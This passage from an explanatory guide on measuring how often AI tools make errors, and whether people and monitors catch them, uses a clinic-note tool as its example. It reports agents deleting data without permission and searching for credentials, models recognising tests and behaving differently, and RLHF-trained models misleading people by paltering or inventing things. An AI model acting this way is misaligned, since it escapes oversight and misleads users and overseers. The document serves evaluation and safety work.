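Here p is the forecast rate, N the number of replies checked and K the number flagged. A lower loss means the forecast made the actual count more probable. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the no-change forecast (a test of whether the simulation was better gave a p-value of 0.66). The simulation was more useful where rates had changed. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, and in 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

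The simulation did better against rate estimates based on the challenging prompts, outperforming them in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this as a confirmed result.

The forecast for calculator hacking was the least accurate. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it tripled to 35.2. A developer who trusted the forecast might have stopped looking for a problem that was getting worse. The invented facts did more damage to the average score, because the formula gives more weight to common behaviours. A team that cares about a rare but deadly error should check that row separately and not rely on an average.

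### Sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users have different conversations with the new model. The researchers separated these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 again with conversations from its own release. Any remaining gap between simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation.

Most of the largest forecasting errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from imitating the service imperfectly. With a perfect imitation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software used in ChatGPT, and it has since fixed this. A note-writing team could make the same mistake by testing with clean audio files when the clinic's software compresses the sound first.

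OpenAI repeated the check for a later model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.5 came within a factor of 1.2 of that model's actual rate in the median category. This measures only how closely the simulation imitated the model, because the test used conversations from the same release. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the old version running until it has measured the actual rates.

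According to the card, OpenAI also predicted how GPT-5.6 would differ from GPT-5.5 by comparing two simulations, so that any fault they shared would largely cancel out.

Changes in what users ask for caused smaller errors, but these are harder to fix. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations. Similarly, a rate measured at a clinic in July may not hold in January, when more patients have coughs.

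OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure errors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily where errors are likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, as in the example with relatives. This helps only if the team knows where errors are likely.

### Simulating agents

Replaying an agent's work is difficult because each step depends on what the last one did. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the team wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the response to each action. They gave this second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to some services.

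Another model tested the realism by comparing the real and simulated versions of a task and picking the one it thought was real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI later used this approach on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The 95% intervals are roughly 0.04% to 0.09% and 0.11% to 0.17%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI treats the results as a guide to risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of risk for outside customers, whose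 tasks are different.

### Models that recognise tests

A measured rate is also misleading if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to detect tests *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, and the clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments as tests.

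The advantage was smaller when a newer model did agents' work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

That check detects awareness only when a model mentions it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, the newer version, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could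 tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, whether or not the model mentioned a test.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites experiments in which researchers raised or lowered this awareness. The effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models in both size and direction, so a team can't apply a standard correction to its test results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, recommends that anyone making a safety claim from a benchmark specify which form of awareness they measured. The practical remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. For the clinic-note tool, that means using real recordings, with interruptions and background noise such as a printer, and avoiding placeholder names such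 as "Test Patient 14".

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing these conversations. Williams and colleagues had each of three GPT-5 models write a new final reply to 100,000 of them. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

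Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but too imprecise for the rates entered in a register.

In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat provides little evidence about such behaviour, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Both studies checked the forecasts using only OpenAI's models and ChatGPT conversations, so the method may work less well for other companies' products.

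### Starting without an earlier deployment

A clinic buying its first note-writing tool has no earlier drafts to replay, but it can test the tool on real consultations. In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, the tool drafts a note from each consultation while the doctor writes her own as before. No draft enters a patient's record, so errors in the drafts can't affect anyone's care. Patients still have to agree to the recording.

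Suppose 20 doctors each see 25 patients a day. In 20 working days, the tool will draft 10,000 notes, about 500 of them from consultations in which a patient mentioned an allergy. If it omits none of those allergies, the upper limit on its omission rate is 0.6%. To find those consultations, software can search the transcripts for words such as "allergic" and "rash", and a clinician can then check the drafts against the recordings. She should also listen to a random sample of the other recordings, because the search can't find an allergy that the microphone or the transcription software missed.

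Silent running can make some omissions look more common than they will be, because doctors may start to describe their findings aloud once they know that a tool will write the note. It can also hide errors that carry over from one note to the next. If the tool consults old notes, a wrong dose in its March draft may reappear in April's, but this can't happen while the drafts stay out of the record. For an agent, silent running works only up to the first action. After that, the team has to simulate the results or compare each proposed action with what a person did.

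A *pilot* covers these gaps by using the tool in real work on a small scale, with extra protection. For example, a second clinician might compare every signed note with the recording on the same day. Doctors who volunteer for a pilot tend to be keen and careful, so the team should also include some who are neither.

The team should also decide in advance when to stop. One possible rule is to halt the pilot if the tool omits an allergy in three or more of the first 300 consultations that mention one. If the true omission rate is 2%, this rule has a 94% chance of stopping the pilot. If the true rate is 0.2%, the chance is 2%. For errors that could kill, the team may prefer to stop after the first one and accept some false alarms.

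Some errors are too rare for either method, so the team has to ask experts. Each expert should answer separately and give a range, such as "between 1 and 20 in 10,000 letters", because a single figure doesn't show how unsure they are. The team can test the experts' judgement by first asking them about error types it has already counted. If most of an expert's ranges don't contain the true rate, the ranges are too narrow. It also helps to break the question into parts that somebody has counted. For example, to estimate how often a note will end up in the wrong patient's record, the team can start with how often staff already have to move misfiled notes.

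The team can combine an expert estimate with later data by treating the estimate as a small imaginary sample. Suppose the experts think an error occurs in about 1% of notes and almost certainly in fewer than 3%. That is about as informative as finding one error in a sample of 100 notes. If a silent run then finds no errors in 300 notes, the combined estimate is 1 in 400, or 0.25%, with an upper limit of about 0.75%. The data alone would give an upper limit of 1%. The reduction comes entirely from the experts' opinion, so the register should show both figures. Williams and colleagues use a much weaker version of this method to avoid forecasts of exactly zero. They add half an error and half a correct output to each count, which would turn 0 in 300 into 0.17%.

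Each occurrence entry should make clear where its number came from. These examples are invented:

| Error type | Occurrence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted allergy | 6 in 300 consultations with an allergy mentioned (2%; interval 0.7% to 4.3%) | Test recordings |
| Note in the wrong patient's record | 0 in 3,000 notes (upper limit 0.1%) | Pilot |
| Referral letter sent before the doctor's correction | 1 to 20 in 10,000 letters | Three staff members' estimates; no count yet |

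## Testing whether users will notice the error

In the invented register, testers removed 40 allergies from drafts and doctors restored 12 of them, which gives a detectability of 30%. Before running a test like this, a team should work out where a doctor's review can fail.

### The steps of noticing

A doctor corrects a missing allergy only if she looks at the draft, has something to compare it with, notices that the allergy is missing, and adds it before signing. In this invented breakdown, each percentage is the share of doctors who complete a step, out of those who completed all the earlier steps.

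| Step | How it can fail | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Look | She signs without reading the section on allergies | 70% |
| Compare | She has forgotten the remark, and the transcript is on another screen | 80% |
| Recognise | She could remember the remark, but nothing in the draft reminds her of it | 60% |
| Act | She means to fix the draft after the next patient, and doesn't | 90% |

Multiplying the four figures gives about 30%. If the developer displays every allergy from the recording beside the draft, the second figure might rise to 100% and the third to 90%, which would bring the total to 57%. Doctors who don't look would still miss the allergy.

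A survey at a Romanian hospital suggests 70% is a realistic figure for the first step. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. On average, these 56 said they checked 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Sixty-four per cent had seen an error that could have affected a patient's care. Most used ChatGPT rather than a dedicated tool, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

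### What makes an error hard to see

Reviewers are good at catching obvious mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's drafts are harder to check because a misheard word may end up in a fluent sentence.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbots' answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers also changed the evaluation forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause.

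A reader who suspects an error still needs a source to check against, and a colleague who wasn't in the room has only the recording or transcript. Access to the source can also matter legally, because how a US rule applies to medical software depends partly on whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

Checking also takes time. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For a doctor with 25 patients a day, that is almost two hours of editing, and a clinic that bought the tool to save time will probably allow less time than that.

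A long run of correct drafts makes the next error harder to notice. Suppose patients mention an allergy in one consultation in 20, and the tool omits 2% of these allergies from its drafts. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day will then get a draft with a missing allergy about once every 40 working days. If she notices 30% of these omissions, she will find one roughly every six months, and her checks will seem unnecessary on all other days.

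*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who classified 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

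| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misclassified more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because it compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it includes any help the right suggestions gave. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but they would also see fewer errors to make them wary.

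People can be as credulous towards other people as towards AI systems. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the experimenters said it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Automation bias can also make omissions harder to notice. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the NHS breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI failed to mark when they worked without AI, but 39% when they worked with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at the unmarked cancers less often and for less time. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without AI. If the clinic-note tool highlights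 doubtful words, doctors might similarly pay less attention to everything else.

### Designing a seeded-error test

In a *seeded-error test*, testers plant known errors in outputs and count how many the reviewers correct. Doctors who will use the clinic-note tool could hold consultations with actors and then review the drafts, some of which the testers have altered. They should work at their usual pace, with the next patient waiting, and sign the notes in a copy of the record system so that no planted error can reach a real patient. Giving doctors transcripts of other people's consultations would be cheaper, but they couldn't check the drafts against their own memory of the visit. The transcript version suits a clinic where colleagues sign each other's notes.

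A realistic error rate is the hardest condition to meet. If one note in 1,000 omits an allergy, doctors would have to review about 40,000 notes to encounter 40 such omissions. If testers plant an error in one of every ten notes, they need only 400 notes, which 20 doctors could split so that each reviews 20 notes with two errors. Acting out a 15-minute consultation for each of those notes would still take 100 hours.

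The higher frequency of errors in the test will probably make them seem easier to notice than they would be in real use, since a doctor who finds one error may start looking for more. The testers can reduce this effect by starting each session with several correct drafts. They can also compare how often doctors catch their first planted error with how often they catch their second.

The test needs enough errors of each important type, because users who catch garbled words may still overlook a missing allergy. The best errors to plant are ones the team has already found in the tool's outputs, since invented errors can be too easy to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers looked for 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Making good errors required deleting text as well as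 inserting mistakes. For example, one deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

Testers can also leave signs of editing when they plant an error. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. If a tester deletes the penicillin allergy from a clinic note but leaves "avoid penicillin" in the treatment plan, the tester has planted a contradiction instead of an omission. Before the test, the team can show pairs of altered and unaltered notes to someone who hasn't heard the consultations. If that person can tell which notes were altered, the errors need rewriting.

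Participants shouldn't know that the testers have planted errors, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. They still have to consent, but if an ethics committee approves, the testers can describe the study as research on how doctors work with drafts and explain the planted errors afterwards.

Most of the drafts in the test should be correct, and the testers should count unnecessary changes to them. Otherwise, a doctor who rewrites every draft would get a perfect score.

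The main result should be based on the note the doctor signs. The doctor may correct the error, replace it with another error, query it but leave it in, or pass over it. Only corrections count towards detectability, but the other outcomes help the developer decide what to fix. For example, if many doctors query an error without correcting it, the tool may make editing too awkward.

A test with 40 planted omissions still has a wide margin of error. With 12 corrections out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate runs from about 17% to 47%. We expect 200 omissions in 10,000 consultations where a patient mentions an allergy, so between about 107 and 167 would remain in signed notes. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because each doctor's two results are not independent of each other.

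### From suspicion to correction

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people with planted errors in a different field, the scoring of teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later excluded eight of the altered scores, for example because the experts had not agreed on the right score or could not have checked it from the video.

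The experts disagreed with the planted scores in 44% of cases and with correct AI scores in 10%. They caught excessive praise more often (51%) than excessive criticism (40%). Larger errors were also easier to catch:

| Size of planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The conditions probably made the errors easier to catch than in ordinary use. More than a quarter of the scores were false, and the instructions included the warning "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy". The exclusions also removed errors that experts didn't know enough to notice. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts had accepted it as essentially correct until the AI pointed out the mistake. On the other hand, some experts may have honestly agreed with a planted score, because teaching quality is more a matter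 of opinion than a missing allergy is.

When errors are rare, a false-alarm rate of 10% can produce many more false alarms than correct detections. If 20 of 1,000 AI scores were wrong, experts with the same rates would doubt about 9 of the wrong scores and 98 of the correct ones. People whose doubts are usually wrong may stop acting on them.

The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But the experts had already scored each video, so keeping their score was often the right response to a false AI score. In the clinic, by contrast, the draft becomes the record unless the doctor changes it. A team therefore can't use the 44% as a correction rate, or treat the low revision rate as proof that people fail to act.

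### Following real errors through review

A team can also look for errors the tool made on its own and check whether reviewers corrected them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that did this at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians each wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first without help and then by editing a language model's drafts. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

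That is a detection rate of 83%, but it comes from a single error and six people. Even if the six results were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to almost 100%. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same cases in a session that ended only an hour before, so they could compare the draft with an unusually fresh memory of the case.

For the omissions, the researchers instead checked whether the physicians had included the missing items in the notes they wrote without the model, and found that 21 of 36 notes (58%) lacked them too. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. That may be true, but busy physicians can also forget important items. The detectability column needs to show how often the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, and the published audit doesn't report this.

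The study also illustrates why a test should include correct text. Three other physicians rated the notes on a five-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. They gave the unedited drafts 4.45 for correctness and 4.34 for completeness, and the edited versions 4.38 and 4.23. Editing may have removed some correct details, but the differences were small and were not statistically significant in a smaller analysis that excluded repeated ratings of the same drafts.

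### Warnings, explanations and training

Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is weak. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study had a clear warning and still accepted more than half of the planted errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Neither study included a group without the warning or training, so both measures may have helped a little, but they were clearly not enough by themselves.

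In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposes showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system produces its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment didn't test these ideas.

Explanations can even lead people to trust an AI when they shouldn't. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings of this in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, including those of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that a persuasive one can increase a clinician's trust without helping them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

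Giving the doctor evidence she can check is more promising than giving her an argument for the AI's answer. A link from each statement in the draft to the matching sentence in the transcript would help her find an invented examination. It wouldn't help her find a missing allergy, because the draft contains no statement to link from, so she also needs a list drawn directly from the recording. A confirmation prompt, like those in the web agent's worked example, helps only if the person has something to check before clicking. Software-assisted review, as in the CARE study, should be tested separately as an automatic monitor.

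Another approach is to teach people where the system tends to fail. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide which failure patterns are worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct outputs that fit the pattern

A lesson with high coverage applies to many of the errors, and a high error ratio keeps people who follow the lesson from distrusting too many correct outputs. The researchers used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, so at least one output in three is wrong. Omitted allergies, at 2%, have a ratio of about 0.02. They may still be worth teaching because they can kill, but a doctor who looks for them will nearly always find that the draft is correct.

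In one experiment, 20 participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions and decided whether they would use a language model to answer each one. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail. For questions on general facts, accuracy rose from 13% to 87%, but for questions on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions of the model to questions that the descriptions didn't fit.

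The result is encouraging but doesn't show that teaching helps people catch errors. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and they predicted failures without reading the model's answers. In an earlier study, the same kind of lesson did not improve how accurately people answered questions with the model's help. For the clinic-note tool, the team should teach one group of doctors that the tool often omits allergies mentioned in passing, then give the same seeded-error test to both that group and doctors who weren't taught this.

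The benefits may fade, and doctors' own skills may too. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, they found a growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. The result is still a good reason to repeat a detectability test after doctors have used the tool for a while.

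### Does training on human approval hide errors?

Retraining a model can also change how easily users notice its errors. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If raters overlook an error, they may give the output a high rating. In theory, a model could therefore learn to make errors that are harder to notice.

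*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice a model's errors, using two small models that are now far out of date. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each one. After the model was trained with a reward designed for this task, people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before. In a programming task, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models' accuracy barely improved in either task.

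These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They didn't repeat every experiment, so the effect could still exist. The programming experiment also tested approval training only indirectly, because its reward came from passing the two easiest tests of each program rather than from people's ratings.

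Other work suggests that training can change how a model misleads people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace. After RLHF, *paltering* (misleading someone with selected true statements) harmed their decisions more than before, while vague wording harmed them less. Paltering matters for error analysis because it works by omission. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing people's beliefs misbehaved substantially more, including by making things up. Rewards that also considered how the model persuaded people, combined with better starting models and explicit guidance, reduced the problem. Persuasion is a more extreme goal than approval, so an ordinary writing tool may show a much weaker effect.

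A developer can create the same incentive by accident. Suppose the clinic-note team retrains its model on drafts that doctors signed without changes. In 1,000 consultations where an allergy is mentioned, the tool leaves the allergy out of 20 drafts, and doctors overlook 14 of these omissions. If the doctors make no other changes to those 14 drafts, they will enter the training data as good examples. The team should check a sample of unchanged drafts against the recordings before training on them, and repeat the seeded-error test with errors from the new model.

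## Testing whether automatic monitors will catch the error

If doctors restore only 30% of missing allergies, the developer of the clinic-note tool may want software to look for them too. A *monitor* is an automatic check on a system's outputs or actions. For each error type, the team needs to know the monitor's *recall*, the share of errors it catches, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs it flags.

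### What each kind of monitor can see

A *fixed rule* tests for something a person has specified in advance, such as a dose above the usual maximum. A *source comparison* checks the draft against the transcript or recording. An *uncertainty measure* looks for signs that the model was unsure, for example by having it write the draft several times and seeing which statements change. A *second model* can check the draft for mistakes. The table shows how each monitor would probably handle four errors if the second model sees only the draft.

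| Error | Fixed rule | Comparison with transcript | Uncertainty measure | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times the usual maximum | Catches it | Catches it if the transcript is right | Misses it if the model copied the dose | Probably catches it |
| "Fifty" misheard for "fifteen", both plausible doses | Misses it | Misses it, because the transcript has the same mistake | Misses it, because every draft copies the mistake | Misses it |
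| Missing allergy | Catches it only if an older record lists it | Catches it if the check starts from the transcript | Catches it only if some drafts include it | Misses it |
| Examination that never took place | Misses it | Catches it | Often catches it | Probably misses it |

A rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can read it to see what it covers. A second model checking for errors can also catch more of them when it can run exact calculations. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested how many of the errors AI reviewers found. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of numerical errors when it could only read, and 91% when it could also run code. For mathematical errors, the figures were 55% and 71%. Running code made no clear difference for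 the machine-learning papers, which had fewer calculations to check.

A source comparison that only checks each sentence of the draft against the transcript can find inventions but not omissions. To find omissions, it must also check each statement in the transcript against the draft. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) treats omissions as a separate problem and presents a check for them that runs on a small language-processing model.

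The monitor also has to consult the source every time. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. The researchers' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47%. In machine learning, forced retrieval made no clear difference, probably because the models had already learned much of the literature. A model can't have learned in advance what a patient said to her doctor, so a monitor that checks clinic notes needs the transcript.

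Giving a monitor a reference text can make it worse at finding errors within the text it is checking. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small language models vote on whether short factual claims were true. The panel accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims without a reference text and 13.8% with one, probably because the models given a reference checked only whether each claim agreed with it.

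The same study shows the limits of using disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. When the researchers changed numbers in true claims, the panel accepted 43% of the resulting false claims. Looking up a reference whenever the three models disagreed reduced this to 20%. In all the remaining cases, the models had agreed on the wrong answer, so no lookup was triggered. Looking up a reference for every claim the panel accepted reduced the figure to zero.

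### Recall by error type

Developers sometimes ask a model to review its own work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work, including code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors of different types. The model caught about half of the factual errors, about a fifth of the missing content, and only 13% to 18% of the contextual errors, which made something unsuitable for its intended setting. It caught about 27% of the errors overall, which is well below its rate for factual errors and above its rates for missing content and contextual errors.

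The first version of Song's paper reported that reviewing in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation, worked better than reviewing in the original session. Song later excluded one run because its records could not be confirmed as real model output. After that, the advantage over a single self-review was no longer statistically significant, though a fresh session still did better than a second review in the original session. A team therefore shouldn't count a fresh session of the same model as an independent check.

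Other studies also found large differences between error types. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,024 radiology reports with planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large on 55 research manuscripts with 145 planted errors. The table gives the results for one model from each study.

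| Study and model | Error type caught most often | Error type caught least often |
|---|---|---|
| Song: Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong facts (48–50%) | Unsuitable for the setting (13–18%) |
| Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | Contradictions about the diagnosis (79%) | Physically impossible findings (41%) |
| Alharbi: Pixtral-Large | Invalid statistical claims (67–71%) | Reversed trends (0%) |
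| Zubeldia and colleagues: GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Wrong numbers (80%) | Misreported citations (18%) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues: GPT-5.5, machine learning | Wrong numbers or mathematics (91%) | Misreported citations (58%) |

The impossible findings included "metal calcifications" in the brain, which any radiologist would reject at once. So a model can miss errors that people catch easily, which is a good reason to use both. However, every report the radiology models checked contained an error, so the study doesn't show how often they would flag a correct report.

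Recall also depends on the model and its instructions. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised recall to 53.3% for Claude and 37.3% for Gemini but hardly changed it for GPT-5.5. In Alharbi's study, adding a sentence that told the models to cross-check the manuscript raised recall from 12% to 22%. Newer models will probably do better, but a team still has to test its own combination of model and instructions.

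Omissions are especially hard for a model to catch when it sees only the finished text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, including the removal of the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions.

The clinic-note team can test its monitor on the same planted errors it used to test doctors. If the monitor catches 32 of 40 missing allergies, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 91%. Running the monitor on more drafts takes little work, so the team can narrow this interval by planting several hundred errors.

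### How many flags are real

High recall doesn't mean that most flags are right. If *p* is the share of sentences that are wrong, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1.5% of sentences in the drafts are wrong, and the monitor has a recall of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 10,000 sentences, 150 are wrong and the monitor flags 132 of them. It also flags 985 of the 9,850 correct sentences. Only 132 of the 1,117 flags, or 12%, mark real errors. In a note of 30 sentences, the doctor would see about three flags, and usually all of them would be false.

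Catching every error would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 13%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.3% for half of the flags to be correct.

Tests with many planted errors make a monitor look much better. If half of the test sentences were wrong, 90% of this monitor's flags would mark real errors. The team should therefore use planted errors to measure recall and ordinary drafts to measure false alarms.

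*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on 1,000 real radiology reports with no planted errors. OpenAI's o3 flagged 192 reports, and physicians confirmed an error in 12 of them (6.3%). The researchers then added a smaller model to remove headers and other clutter before o3 read the reports, and gave o3 a separate prompt to re-examine each suspected error. This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of them correctly (15.9%). The two changes more than halved the number of reports that physicians had to read, without reducing the number of real errors found. But physicians read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors both versions missed.

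Published "false-positive rates" can measure different things. Zubeldia and colleagues report rates below 10% for most systems, but these are the share of flags that were clearly false in papers without planted errors. In the formula, *f* is the share of correct sentences that a system flags, so these rates can't replace it. Their average also combines types of flags with different rates. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers were false, and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues.

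### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

Many monitors give each sentence a score, and the team decides how bad a score must be before the monitor raises a flag. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for choosing this threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a chosen limit. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied it to medical summaries written by the language model Llama-3.3-70B. For unsupported statements, it works like this:

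1. GPT-5 labels each sentence in a set of summaries as supported by the source or not. The method treats these labels as the truth.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, judges each sentence five times, giving 1 for supported, 0.5 for partly supported and 0 for unsupported. CARE averages the five scores.
3. CARE flags every sentence whose average is at or below a threshold. It uses the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition:

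(documents with a missed error + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is the number of labelled documents, and α is the highest acceptable miss rate, which the researchers set at 15%. A document counts as missed if at least one unsupported sentence in it has no flag. In this invented example, *n* is 99:

| Threshold | Documents with a missed error | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 18% |
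| 0.7 | 13 | 14% |
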